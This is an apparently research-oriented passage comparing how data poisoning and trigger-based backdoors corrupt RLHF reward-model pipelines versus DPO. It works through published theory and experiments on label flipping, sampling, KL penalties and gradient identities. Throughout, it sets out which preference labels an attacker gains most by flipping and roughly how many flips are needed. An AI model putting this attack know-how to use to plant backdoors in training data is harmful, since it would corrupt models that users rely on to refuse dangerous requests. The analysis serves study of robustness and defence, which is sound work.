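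The 2% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the starting policy had a 0.2% chance of complying, PPO would sample no harmful answers in about two-thirds of runs at the lower poisoning rate. With a 20% chance, it would sample about 42, nearly as many as in the original example at 5%. An attacker could gain about as much by making the starting policy ten times as likely to comply as by flipping ten times as many labels.

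The calculation also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO, as Rando and Tramèr did. If the developer doesn't, PPO's count falls to zero, while DPO still trains on its 212 pairs.

The rarity of harmful answers may also weaken the training signal. If 98% of the answers are safe, nearly all answers score about as expected, so PPO has little to reinforce. Suppose harmful answers score $m$ points higher than safe ones. The variance of the scores is then $0.02\times0.98\times m^2$, about one-thirteenth of what it would be if the two kinds of answer were equally common. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when rewards vary little.

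That would help explain why the reward model can fail at a poisoning rate of 0.5% without corrupting the policy. Its accuracy at that rate was still close to chance, so its preference for harmful answers was probably weak, and few prompts triggered it. Higher poisoning rates strengthen the preference and add more triggered prompts, which Rando and Tramèr suggest help PPO discover the harmful behaviour.

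However, the number of harmful answers sampled does not by itself explain one of their results. The attack was weaker with two passes at a poisoning rate of 3% than with one pass at 5%, even though the two passes would give about 51 harmful answers under the same assumption, compared with 43 for the single pass. A second pass also doubles the number of ordinary prompts, on which PPO rewards safe answers. There are about 32 ordinary prompts for each triggered one at 3%, compared with 19 at 5%. If the policy applies what it learns from ordinary prompts to triggered ones, this ratio may matter more than the number of harmful answers. The reward model was also less confident at the lower rate.

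Sanderson and colleagues' experiment with poisoned fine-tuning data comes closest to testing the sampling explanation. The poisoned data made PPO easier to corrupt, as the explanation predicts. But it also made DPO easier to corrupt, and DPO does not sample from the policy, so at least part of the effect must have another cause. The poisoned data probably also changed the reference model, which is normally the fine-tuned model itself, so that the KL penalty no longer favoured refusing. A cleaner test would hold the poisoned reward model and the reference model fixed and vary only how often the starting policy gives harmful answers.

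Counting flipped pairs may also overstate DPO's exposure, because a model can learn to rank an answer highly without learning to write it. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model generated no correct routes itself. The gap between ranking and writing should be smaller in an attack, because harmful answers are much easier to write than Hamiltonian cycles. Even so, training on 212 pairs is not equivalent to PPO rewarding 212 harmful answers that the policy wrote.

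### Where each method measures divergence

DPO and PPO both use beta and a reference model, so a KL penalty does not by itself explain any difference between them. The difference may come from which answers the penalty covers. PPO applies it to answers the policy generates, so a policy that drifts towards a strange answer will eventually generate that answer and incur the penalty. The DPO loss contains the same log ratios, but only for answers in the preference dataset.

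*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that even with unlimited data, the DPO loss determines the policy only on answers that the data cover. On other answers, the policy can do anything without increasing the loss.

A policy can move probability to an answer that no annotator has judged without changing its DPO loss. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives A and B almost exactly 50% each and C one chance in a million. People like A and B equally, and the dataset compares only those two. Lowering A and B to 18.4% each reduces their implicit rewards by the same amount, so the DPO loss stays exactly the same, even though C now gets the remaining 63.2%. PPO would soon sample C, and with beta at 0.1, its KL penalty would subtract about 1.34 from the score each time.

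*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) considers the extreme case of this example, in which the reference model never gives the third answer. It proves that a DPO policy can then have an accurate implicit reward on the answers in the data while diverging infinitely from the reference model. DPO needs "global coverage", which means that the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every answer that any policy under consideration might choose. For PPO, covering policies close to the reference model is enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses this result to explain why PPO does better than DPO when the preference data are not diverse.

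The guarantee for PPO depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. Suppose they all lie between $-R$ and $R$. The best policy under the penalized objective must do at least as well as the reference model, which incurs no penalty, so its penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward. That gain is at most $2R$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

Developers often clip or normalize rewards, so the assumption that rewards are bounded is realistic, but the resulting limit on KL divergence is loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and beta at 0.1, the limit is 100. If the reference model gives harmful answers to 2% of triggered requests, a policy that always gives them can have a divergence of only 3.9 on those prompts. Song and colleagues warn that a bounded divergence still permits very large changes in the probability of individual answers.

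A more basic objection is that sampling does not catch drift that the reward model rewards, and a poisoned reward model rewards the behaviour the attacker wants. In the example with three answers, if the reward model scored C 1.44 points higher than A and B, the exact solution of PPO's objective would also give C about 63%. If harmful answers start at 2% and beta is 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.39 raises them to 50%, and an advantage of 1 raises them to 99.8%. The KL penalty therefore protects the policy when the reward model favours harmful answers only slightly, but hardly protects it when the advantage is large.

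Song and colleagues' performance guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor either. It limits the loss in average reward when the reward model's average error is small. A policy that misbehaves on one prompt in 200 can still have a high average reward, and the misbehaviour may be far rarer when users don't know the trigger.

Still, DPO does drift more, and Song and colleagues tested the cause by adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss. Their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), measures the penalty on the policy's own answers and does not add a reward model. They trained two Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using three random seeds for each method.

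| Model | Training | Divergence from the reference model | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.90 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.07 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 68.95 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 48.98 | 50.5% |

The added penalty cut the divergence by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one. It also limited the divergence when Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five epochs, the same length as Pathmanathan and colleagues' longest runs. But Song and colleagues did not flip any labels. A natural next experiment would be to train HyPO and DPO on the same poisoned comparisons. If HyPO withstood higher poisoning rates than DPO, where a method measures divergence would partly explain DPO's vulnerability.

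Rando and Tramèr's results don't show whether the KL penalty weakens the attack. They adjusted the KL coefficient to prevent badly formed text, not to measure this effect. Their reference model was also the one they had fine-tuned on poisoned data, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that had already been trained on harmful answers after the trigger. Their PPO objective included another term, absent from DPO, that trained the policy on ordinary pretraining text to preserve its abilities. That term might also have limited how much the policy changed.

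### The "two-level" suggestion

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's "two-level learning structure", with reward learning followed by reinforcement learning, may make it robust to efficient attacks, meaning those that flip selected labels. They did not test this idea by changing either stage, and they do not specify what the second level filters out. Averaging, sampling and the KL penalty are all possible mechanisms.

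Wu's results give some unexpected support to the idea that the pipeline filters out flipped labels, although they point to the reward model as the filter and not to PPO. Wu flipped either the 30% of comparisons with the widest margins or the 30% with the narrowest. The reward model stayed largely intact when the widest were flipped but lost nearly all of its signal when the narrowest were. For DeBERTa, 23% of the model's preferences changed in the first case and 40% in the second, compared with 44% when Wu flipped half of all labels at random. In DPO, by contrast, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping the 25% of comparisons with the widest margins did as much harm as flipping 50% at random.

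If both results hold up, the most effective comparisons to flip when attacking DPO are among the least effective when attacking a reward model, at least without a trigger. However, Wu counted changed preferences across the whole range of Anthropic's data, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues measured the harmfulness of answers. Flipping the most clear-cut comparisons could leave most rankings unchanged and still teach a model to comply with dangerous requests.

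## 2025: A theoretical analysis in which DPO can be the harder target

In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, DPO was easier to corrupt than the reward-model pipeline. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), published the year before, proves that steering DPO can take more poisoned comparisons than steering the pipeline if the attacker's target is far enough from the reference model. The core of the argument is easy to check, but it applies to a version of DPO with an extra penalty. On a dataset the size of Anthropic's, it shows that DPO is harder to steer only when the attack is very large.

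### An attacker who adds comparisons

The attacker in this analysis has a target policy that specifies a probability for every answer to every prompt. The attacker adds comparisons to a dataset, without changing its existing records, until training produces a policy within a small tolerance of the target. The analysis measures the attacker's effort by the number of comparisons added.

Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the existing data, the reference model and the training method, and can find a pair of answers whose features differ by any chosen amount. The features are a fixed list of numbers describing a prompt and an answer. The reward model is linear, so an answer's score is $\omega\cdot\phi(x,y)$, the features $\phi$ weighted by the parameters $\omega$. The policy is log-linear, so an answer's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))$, with features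 $\psi$ and parameters $\theta$. Every feature vector has a norm of at most 1. In a real language model, training changes the features as well as their weights.

Both training losses include a quadratic penalty that the versions described earlier lack. The reward-model loss adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$, which keeps the reward parameters small. The DPO loss adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$, which keeps the policy's parameters near the reference model's. This second penalty is separate from beta, and the theorem's result depends mainly on it.

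### Why DPO's cost grows with distance

Nika and colleagues prove their lower bound for DPO with constrained optimization, but a short calculation gives the same result. Let $u=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the distance and direction that training has moved the policy, and let $m_i$ be the implicit-reward margin of comparison $i$. At the minimum of the loss, the pull of the comparisons exactly balances the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero and taking its inner product with $u$ gives

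$$\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2=\sum_i \frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}}.$$

Each term on the right is at most $\xi_{\max}\approx 0.2785$, a value reached when the comparison's margin is 1.278. A comparison contributes much less if its margin is far smaller, because its gradient hardly points in the direction of the move, or far larger, because the model already fits its label and the gradient is small. Holding the policy at distance $\lVert u\rVert$ therefore takes at least $\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2/\xi_{\max}$ comparisons, and doubling the distance quadruples this minimum.

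The existing comparisons count towards this total. In the best case for the attacker, all $N$ of them already pull towards the target at full strength, so the attacker has to supply only the rest. If $\Delta$ is the distance from the reference model's parameters to the target's, and $\epsilon'$ sets the tolerance, the bound is, apart from rounding,

$$n_{\mathrm{DPO}}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{\xi_{\max}}\big(\Delta-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2-N.$$

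### Dividing one bound by the other

In the reward-model pipeline, the attacker needs the reward model to learn parameters $\omega^\dagger$ for which the second stage produces the target policy. Nika and colleagues construct an attack that does this with many copies of a single comparison. For single answers to single prompts, with no discounting of later rewards, its cost gives an upper bound:

$$n_{\mathrm{RM}}\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{1}{\xi_{\max}}\Big(\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2N\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert\Big)\right\rceil.$$

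The first term accounts for overcoming the quadratic penalty. The second accounts for overriding the existing data in the worst case, when every record works against the attack. The paper also analyses a pipeline without a KL penalty. The best policy then gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so the attacker only has to make the desired answer score highest, and the bound depends on the number of prompts and answers.

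Theorem 6.1 in the paper defines $\kappa$ as the lower bound for DPO divided by the upper bound for the reward-model pipeline, which gives $n_{\mathrm{DPO}}\ge\kappa\,n_{\mathrm{RM}}$. DPO is therefore harder to attack when $\kappa$ is greater than 1. When $\kappa$ is less than 1, the theorem doesn't determine which method is harder to attack, because the true values of $n$ could be far from either bound. $\kappa$ grows with the target policy's distance from the reference model, which Nika and colleagues interpret as a stronger tendency of DPO to stay near the reference model under attack.

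The effect is clearest when there are no existing data. Suppose lambda is 1, beta is 0.1, both methods use the same features, and the target is 20 units from the reference model. The attacker needs about 1,440 comparisons against DPO and at most 15 against the pipeline. This is because the pipeline's second stage divides the reward by beta, so the attacker can move the policy by 20 units by moving the reward parameters by only 2. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so the shorter move takes far fewer comparisons.

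However, the same lambda does not restrain the two methods equally. Substituting $\omega=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ turns the DPO loss into the reward-model loss with a penalty coefficient of $\lambda/\beta^2$ instead of $\lambda$. At beta 0.1, DPO's penalty is 100 times as heavy. If the developer gave the reward model the heavier penalty too, the two methods would produce identical policies from identical data, and kappa could never exceed 1. The theorem's advantage for DPO, at least when the features are the same, comes entirely from this difference in regularization.

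The comparison is still meaningful, because a developer might well use the same default weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, for both models. When DPO trains only a LoRA correction, as in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, weight decay shrinks the correction, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. But the advantage would then come from a training setting that the developer could change in either method.

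### How far away the target has to be

With a real dataset, the lower bound for DPO says nothing until the target is a long way off. For the 42,537 Anthropic comparisons and lambda at 1, the bound is positive only if

$$\Delta>\sqrt{0.2785\times 42{,}537}\approx 109.$$

This ignores the tolerance, which would raise the threshold. If the target reward parameters have length 1, kappa exceeds 1 only when the distance exceeds $\sqrt{1+2N+\xi_{\max}N}\approx 311$.

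Assuming that $\omega^\dagger$ has a length of 1 makes the theorem's threshold easier to reach. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward that produces the target is the target policy's implicit reward. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the length of $\omega^\dagger$ is therefore beta times the distance, and a length of 1 at a distance of 311 would require a beta of about 0.003. At a beta of 0.1, the length of $\omega^\dagger$ grows with the distance, and the threshold rises to about 8,600. The table shows how the thresholds change with lambda.

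| Lambda | DPO bound is positive | Kappa exceeds 1, reward parameters of length 1 | Kappa exceeds 1, same features, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 311 | 8,595 |
| 10 | 34 | 98 | 861 |
| 100 | 11 | 31 | 87 |

Because no feature vector is longer than 1, moving the policy's parameters a distance of $\Delta$ changes the log odds between two answers by at most $2\Delta$. Raising the chance of a harmful answer from 2% to 98% changes its log odds by 7.8, which may take a move of only 3.9 units. For a target that close, with lambda at 1, the lower bound is negative (56 minus 42,537). The attacker would need about 780 such changes, in unrelated feature directions, to put the target 109 units away. A backdoor that a model represents with a single feature could be much closer than that.

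Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative when the target is too close or the existing dataset too large. They argue that assuming otherwise is not restrictive, because in practice the target often differs greatly from the reference model. The calculation above suggests that it is restrictive. By the same reasoning, 42,537 comparisons of any kind could move the model at most 109 units, even if they all moved it in the same direction. Raising lambda doesn't help, because it shortens both distances equally. The bound therefore applies only to targets further from the reference model than the developer's own data could move the model.

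Kappa can exceed 1 only if the DPO attack requires more added comparisons than the upper bound for the pipeline. With reward parameters of length 1, that bound is at least $2N/\xi_{\max}$, or about 305,500 comparisons, whatever the value of lambda. The attacker would have written 88% of the resulting dataset. By contrast, Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack on DPO altered 212 comparisons.

### Error bounds for corrupted labels

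Other theoretical work analyzes how much harm an attacker can do by corrupting a given share of the labels, which is closer to what the experiments measured. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study this for both methods, again with linear rewards and log-linear policies. Their attacker inspects the whole dataset and then replaces at most a share $\alpha$ of the labels with any values. This covers selected flips but not triggers, because the prompts stay unchanged. They measure harm as the gap in average true reward between a good policy and the trained one.

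In this setting, both methods reduce to the same problem, which is to estimate the parameters of a logistic regression from the differences between the features of the two answers. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the regularization term, the error in the estimated parameters is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. More data shrink the second term but not the first. Corrupting 5% of the labels instead of 0.5% multiplies the first term by about 3.2 in both methods.

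The methods differ in how this error becomes a loss of reward. Zhou and colleagues multiply the error by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the answers a policy would choose. For the pipeline, the data need to cover only the good policy used for comparison. The factor for DPO is often much larger because it reflects the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Zhou and colleagues call this the "key (and only)" difference between the methods, and cite Song and colleagues' proof that standard DPO needs the broader coverage.

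This favours the pipeline, contrary to Theorem 6.1. It could account for a tenfold gap, since the bound depends on the square roots of both the coverage measure and $\alpha$. If the coverage measure were ten times as large for DPO, the bound for DPO at 0.5% would match the bound for the pipeline at 5%. But these are upper bounds, so a larger one for DPO doesn't show that DPO is harmed more.

The pipeline in this analysis also differs from ordinary PPO training because it uses pessimism, which means picking the policy with the best worst-case performance across all reward functions that are plausible given the data. Zhou and colleagues attribute the pipeline's weaker coverage requirement to pessimism. They also give a result for a pipeline that optimizes its estimated reward directly. This result requires data that vary in every feature direction, and its corruption term is proportional to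 $\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

The bounds are loose at realistic poisoning rates. If the reward parameter vector has a length of at most 3, $1/\gamma$ is about 22, and the corruption term is 1.6 at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 4.9 at 5%, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. For comparison, two such vectors can differ by at most 6. Zhou and colleagues note that their $\sqrt{\alpha}$ term does not match the best known lower bound, which is proportional to $\alpha$, so the true effect of a small attack may be much smaller than their bound.

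The analysis also covers developers who randomly flip some labels to protect annotators' privacy, then correct for the known flip rate during training. The correction magnifies the effect of any label that an attacker changes after the privacy step. At a 27% flip rate, it multiplies the attacker's term by about 2.2 in both DPO and reward-model training. The experiments, on a GPT-2 model and 1,697 synthetic comparisons of financial advice, include DPO and a noise-corrected variant but no reward model, so they don't test the predicted difference in coverage.

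### Bounds for the reward-model pipeline alone

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow a stronger attacker, who can change the answers' features as well as the labels. This would include editing a prompt to add a trigger. But they analyse only methods with a reward model, so their bounds don't allow a comparison between DPO and the pipeline.

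Their methods also contain defences that the usual pipeline lacks. If the developer expects a share $\varepsilon$ of records to be corrupted, the method fits the reward model only to the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons to which the model assigns the highest probability. Where the data don't cover every feature direction, the method then chooses a policy pessimistically, much as in Zhou and colleagues' analysis. A well-fitted model assigns low probability to a flipped label on a clear-cut pair, so this trimming should remove it. A consistent set of flips with a trigger could be harder to trim, because a model that has learned the trigger assigns them high probability.

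The effect of corruption depends on the data's coverage. When the data vary in every feature direction, the bound on lost reward is almost proportional to the corrupted share, $\varepsilon$. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or, for small $\varepsilon$, to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 5% to 0.5% therefore lowers the bound almost tenfold in the first case, but only by factors of 3.2 and 1.8 in the others. When coverage is poor, small attacks can do disproportionate harm, as they can when they use a trigger.

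Zhou and colleagues improve the weakest of these results from $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ without trimming, but only for corrupted labels. They also found a reversed inequality in the proof of the first result, which had left out the exponential factor $1/\gamma$. A later revision of Mandal and colleagues' paper includes an exponential factor in that bound.

### Different attacks, different versions of DPO

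Theorem 6.1 doesn't contradict the experiments in which half a percent of the comparisons steered DPO, because it doesn't cover attacks of that size. It also concerns attacks that add comparisons, and Nika and colleagues leave label flips to future work. In the earlier example of 1,000 votes, making B the majority choice took 401 flips, but it would take 801 added votes.

The theorem also defines success differently, requiring the trained policy to match the target on average across all prompts. A backdoor that affects one prompt in 200 changes the distance by at most 0.01, on a scale that runs to 2. If the attacker's tolerance were above 0.01, a model without the backdoor would already count as a success. The theory could describe a backdoor only if the average gave much more weight to prompts containing the trigger. Zhou and colleagues' error bounds have the same limitation as Song and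 colleagues' guarantee, because both concern average reward.

Two simplifications favour DPO in the theoretical comparison. First, the quadratic penalty restrains DPO's policy on every answer, including those missing from the preference data, where the ordinary DPO loss lets it drift. Second, the theorem assumes that the second stage of the pipeline finds the best policy exactly, so a corrupted reward model always produces a corrupted policy. In practice, PPO has to sample harmful answers before it can reinforce them, so the pipeline may be harder to corrupt than the theorem implies.

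The dependence on distance may still carry over to real models. Sanderson and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning data moved the starting model closer to the attacker's target, which could explain why both methods became easier to corrupt. In the pipeline, a closer target requires smaller reward parameters. Stopping early limits how far a model can move, much as a quadratic penalty does. This is consistent with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that their attack on Llama 2 had a weaker effect after fewer epochs.

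## 2026: What one flipped label does to the gradient

The algebra shows that in a linear model, a flipped label affects the reward model's gradient in the same way as the DPO policy's. This casts doubt on one explanation for DPO's apparent weakness, that each label acts directly on the policy with no reward model in between.

### The weight before and after a flip

Take one comparison, and let $m$ be its implicit-reward margin under the original label. The gradient of its DPO loss is

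$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,d_\theta,\qquad d_\theta=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x).$$

The vector $d_\theta$ is the direction that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training moves against the gradient, so the comparison pushes the model along $d_\theta$ with weight $\sigma(-m)$. Flipping the label swaps the two answers, which reverses both the vector and the margin:

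$$\nabla_\theta\,\tilde\ell=+\beta\,\sigma(m)\,d_\theta.$$

| Margin under the original label | Weight before the flip | Weight after it, in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

At a margin of 3, a correct label gets little weight in the gradient, but a flipped one gets about 20 times as much. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a more robust form of DPO, argues that this weighting may amplify label noise.

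A reward model uses the same logistic loss, however, so it gives flipped labels the same extra weight. This weighting also brings training to the right answer when labels disagree. In the example of 1,000 votes, five flips leave 895 votes for A and 105 for B, and the best-fitting margin is the log odds of the vote, 2.143. At that margin, each vote for A has a weight of 0.105 and each vote for B a weight of 0.895. The larger weight on the minority's votes keeps the margin from growing further, because the two sides balance: 895 × 0.105 equals 105 × 0.895.

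### A fixed shift for every flip

The two weights in each row of the table sum to 1, because $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$ for any margin $m$. Subtracting the first gradient from the second therefore removes the weights and leaves $\beta d_\theta$.

Yang and colleagues build their attack on this identity. They study log-linear policies with features $\psi$, as Nika and colleagues did. The normalizing term in the log probability is the same for both answers and cancels, so $d_\theta$ is just the difference between their features, $\Delta\psi=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$. A flip then changes the gradient by

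$$\nabla_\theta\,\tilde\ell-\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\beta\,\Delta\psi,$$

which does not depend on $\theta$. The shift is the same at the start of training, at the end, and at any policy the attacker might want to reach. An attacker who knows the features can work it out for every comparison before training begins.

This result covers only flips without a trigger. An attacker who also adds a string to the prompt can change the features as well as the label. This replaces the vector $\Delta\psi$ instead of just reversing its effect, so the total change in the gradient again depends on the current margin.

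### Attacks as sums of vectors

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a policy with parameters $\theta^\dagger$. On clean data, the gradient at that point is $g^\dagger$, which moves the model away from the target. The attacker must choose flips that shift the gradient by a total of $-g^\dagger$, so that it is zero at the target. Yang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the loss, like the one in Nika and colleagues' analysis, so that the loss has only one minimum. If the gradient at the target is zero, the target is that minimum.

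The 1,000 votes can be described with one feature that is +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B, so $\Delta\psi$ is 2 for a vote for A. This example omits the quadratic penalty. The attacker wants the policy to keep the reference model's odds between A and B, so the target margin is zero. Every weight is then one half, and the 900 votes for A and 100 for B give a net pull of $800\beta$ toward A. Each flip reduces that pull by $2\beta$, so the attack takes 400 flips. One more flip puts B ahead, matching the 401 flips found earlier by counting votes.

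With hundreds of features, each flip also pushes the model in directions the attacker doesn't want, and other flips have to cancel those side effects. Yang and colleagues point out that even deciding whether some set of flips comes within a given distance of the target is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. The one-feature version already includes the classic hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are roughly $10^{578}$ ways to choose 212 comparisons from 42,537. But worst-case hardness doesn't protect a developer much, because an attacker can settle for a good set of flips that isn't the smallest.

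A small set has more effect when its vectors point the same way. The sum of 212 vectors of equal length is 212 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only $\sqrt{212}$, or about 15, times as long if they are all at right angles to each other. Yang and colleagues use the same geometry to prove that an attack with a given number of flips cannot succeed when the target gradient is too long for that many vectors to cancel.

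A trigger may also help align the vectors if the altered comparisons all push along a feature for harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger. Yang and colleagues do not prove this.

### Recovering planted flips in the Stanford data

Yang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing flips on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public dataset of preferences between written responses. They trained a log-linear DPO policy on 20,000 comparisons, using 768 features from a small pretrained language model whose weights stayed fixed. To ensure that a solution existed, they first flipped a few random labels in a small subset and set the target to match the resulting shift. They then tested whether their methods could find those same flips.

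In a subset of 50 comparisons with seven planted flips, both methods found all seven, and the slower one took 0.7 seconds. After retraining, the policy was 0.224 away from the one trained on clean labels, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability. That is about 19 times the reported distance of 0.012 between the policy trained on the recovered flips and the one trained on the planted flips.

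The small distance of 0.012 doesn't show that the method found the right flips. When Yang and colleagues changed a setting so that the slower method missed most of the planted flips, the distance hardly changed. They explain that with so few comparisons, different sets of flips can produce similar policies. The small distance does suggest that an attacker can miss some of the right flips and still produce a similar policy.

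In subsets of 401 comparisons with 10 planted flips, the faster method did better when the feature differences pointed in dissimilar directions. Near-duplicates made it harder to tell which flips were planted. They would often help a real attacker, because their effects add up and one can replace another.

The experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how few flips an attacker needs. Seven flips in 50 is a poisoning rate of 14%, the planted flips guaranteed that the target was reachable, and the policy only assigned probabilities to existing responses. Yang and colleagues use a harder target in their companion paper on defences, one as far from the reference model as the clean policy is, but in the opposite direction. They took 6,000 comparisons for each dataset and measured how much of the target gradient the chosen flips failed to cancel, averaged over three runs.

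| Labels flipped | SHP | Anthropic | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.4% | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 49.3% | 52.0% | 47.8% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| 30% | 10.2% | 17.4% | 15.1% |

Flipping 5% of the Anthropic labels, ten times the rate in the headline attack on DPO, cancelled less than a third of what was required, though a better search might cancel somewhat more. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip a selected 25% of labels when they used no trigger. Both results suggest that reversing a policy on every subject requires flipping a large share of the labels.

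### The same identity in a reward model

The attack paper's appendix gives the corresponding result for reward models. If the reward is linear, $r_\phi(x,y)=\phi\cdot\psi(x,y)$, flipping a label changes the gradient of the reward-model loss by

$$\nabla_\phi\,\tilde\ell_R-\nabla_\phi\,\ell_R=\Delta\psi.$$

The only difference from DPO is the missing factor of beta. In DPO, the implicit reward is beta times the change in log probability, so beta multiplies the gradient of every comparison, whether its label is correct or flipped. It therefore does not change how many correct labels one flipped label can offset.

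The direct effect of labels on the policy's gradient therefore cannot explain why DPO would be easier to corrupt than the reward-model pipeline, where labels affect the reward model just as directly. With exact optimization, the same features and comparable penalties, both methods still reach the same policy.

Two possible sources remain for the difference that Sanderson and colleagues measured. One is the second stage, where PPO can reinforce harmful answers only after the policy samples them. Yang and colleagues warn that the step from a poisoned reward to a policy may depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of policy, so their guarantees for DPO don't extend to the whole pipeline. The other is nonlinearity, because real reward models and language models don't share a fixed set of features.

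### Why wide-margin flips can do more harm

A flip always changes the weight by 1, so the weight cannot explain why flipping comparisons with wide margins works so well. Pathmanathan and colleagues correctly suggested that these flips create the largest errors, but flipping a comparison with a margin of zero changes the gradient by just as much if its feature difference is equally long.

The advantage must come from the vector itself. Let $u=\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the move that training on clean data produces. In a log-linear policy, a comparison's margin after that training is

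$$m=\beta\,\Delta\psi\cdot u.$$

A wide margin therefore means that $\Delta\psi$ is long, or points in the direction clean training moved the model, or both. Dividing $m$ by the length of $u$ gives the component of the flip's shift that points straight back towards the reference model. In this setting, for a given number of flips, flipping the comparisons with the widest margins gives the strongest push towards undoing clean training.

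The same reasoning suggests why ranking by gradient did worse in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model on clean data, then ranked comparisons by measuring each one's gradient against the average. At a margin of 3, a comparison's gradient is less than 5% as long as the shift that a flip would cause, so the ranking would tend to miss the comparisons whose flips have the strongest effect. The average gradient is also close to zero once a model has fitted its data, so its direction may not be very informative.

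In the defence paper, Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length from that of direction. They trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 SHP comparisons and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, where the feature differences were longest, or to push the policy towards the reversed target. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean data, averaged over ten runs for random flips. The last column shows the results with an added quadratic penalty on the distance from the reference model.

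| Flipped labels | DPO | DPO with a quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.069 |
| Random 30% | 0.041 | 0.087 |
| 30% with the longest feature differences | 0.155 | 0.109 |
| 30% chosen for the target | 0.289 | 0.130 |

Without the penalty, flipping the labels with the longest vectors moved the policy almost four times as far as random flips, and choosing flips for the target moved it about seven times as far. Only 42% of the flips chosen for the target were among the 30% with the longest vectors, so direction mattered at least as much as length. Random selection also wastes flips, because the two responses had identical features in 22% of the comparisons, and flipping those labels has no effect.

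The linear account doesn't fit every result. It predicts that wide-margin flips should also push hardest against what a reward model has learned, but in Wenbin Wu's experiments they did less damage to reward models than narrow-margin flips. Wu's measure of damage may explain part of the conflict, as may the fact that real reward models learn their features during training. The account also leaves out the trigger that the selected comparisons carried in Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack at 0.5%.

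### Does a smaller beta help or hurt the attacker?

The attack paper also gives a minimum number of flips. Feature vectors in this analysis have a length of at most 1, so the difference between two has a length of at most 2, and no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$. Cancelling the target gradient exactly therefore takes at least

$$|F|\ge\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. Yang and colleagues infer that a smaller beta weakens each flip, so that an attacker may need more of them to cancel a fixed $g^\dagger$. Yet Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests in 2024 found more harm at lower values of beta.

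The two findings are compatible because $g^\dagger$ is not fixed when beta changes. The honest comparisons that pull the model away from the target have the same factor of beta in their gradients. Writing $u^\dagger=\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the move the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the quadratic penalty, the bound becomes

$$|F|\ge\frac12\left\lVert\,-\sum_i\sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta\psi_i+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,u^\dagger\right\rVert,\qquad m_i=\beta\,\Delta\psi_i\cdot u^\dagger.$$

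Beta no longer multiplies the pull of the honest labels. It remains in two places, and they work in opposite directions.

The first is the quadratic penalty. As beta shrinks, every comparison pulls less on the model, but the penalty's pull towards the reference model does not weaken. The penalty is therefore relatively stronger when beta is small, and the attacker needs more flips to overcome it.

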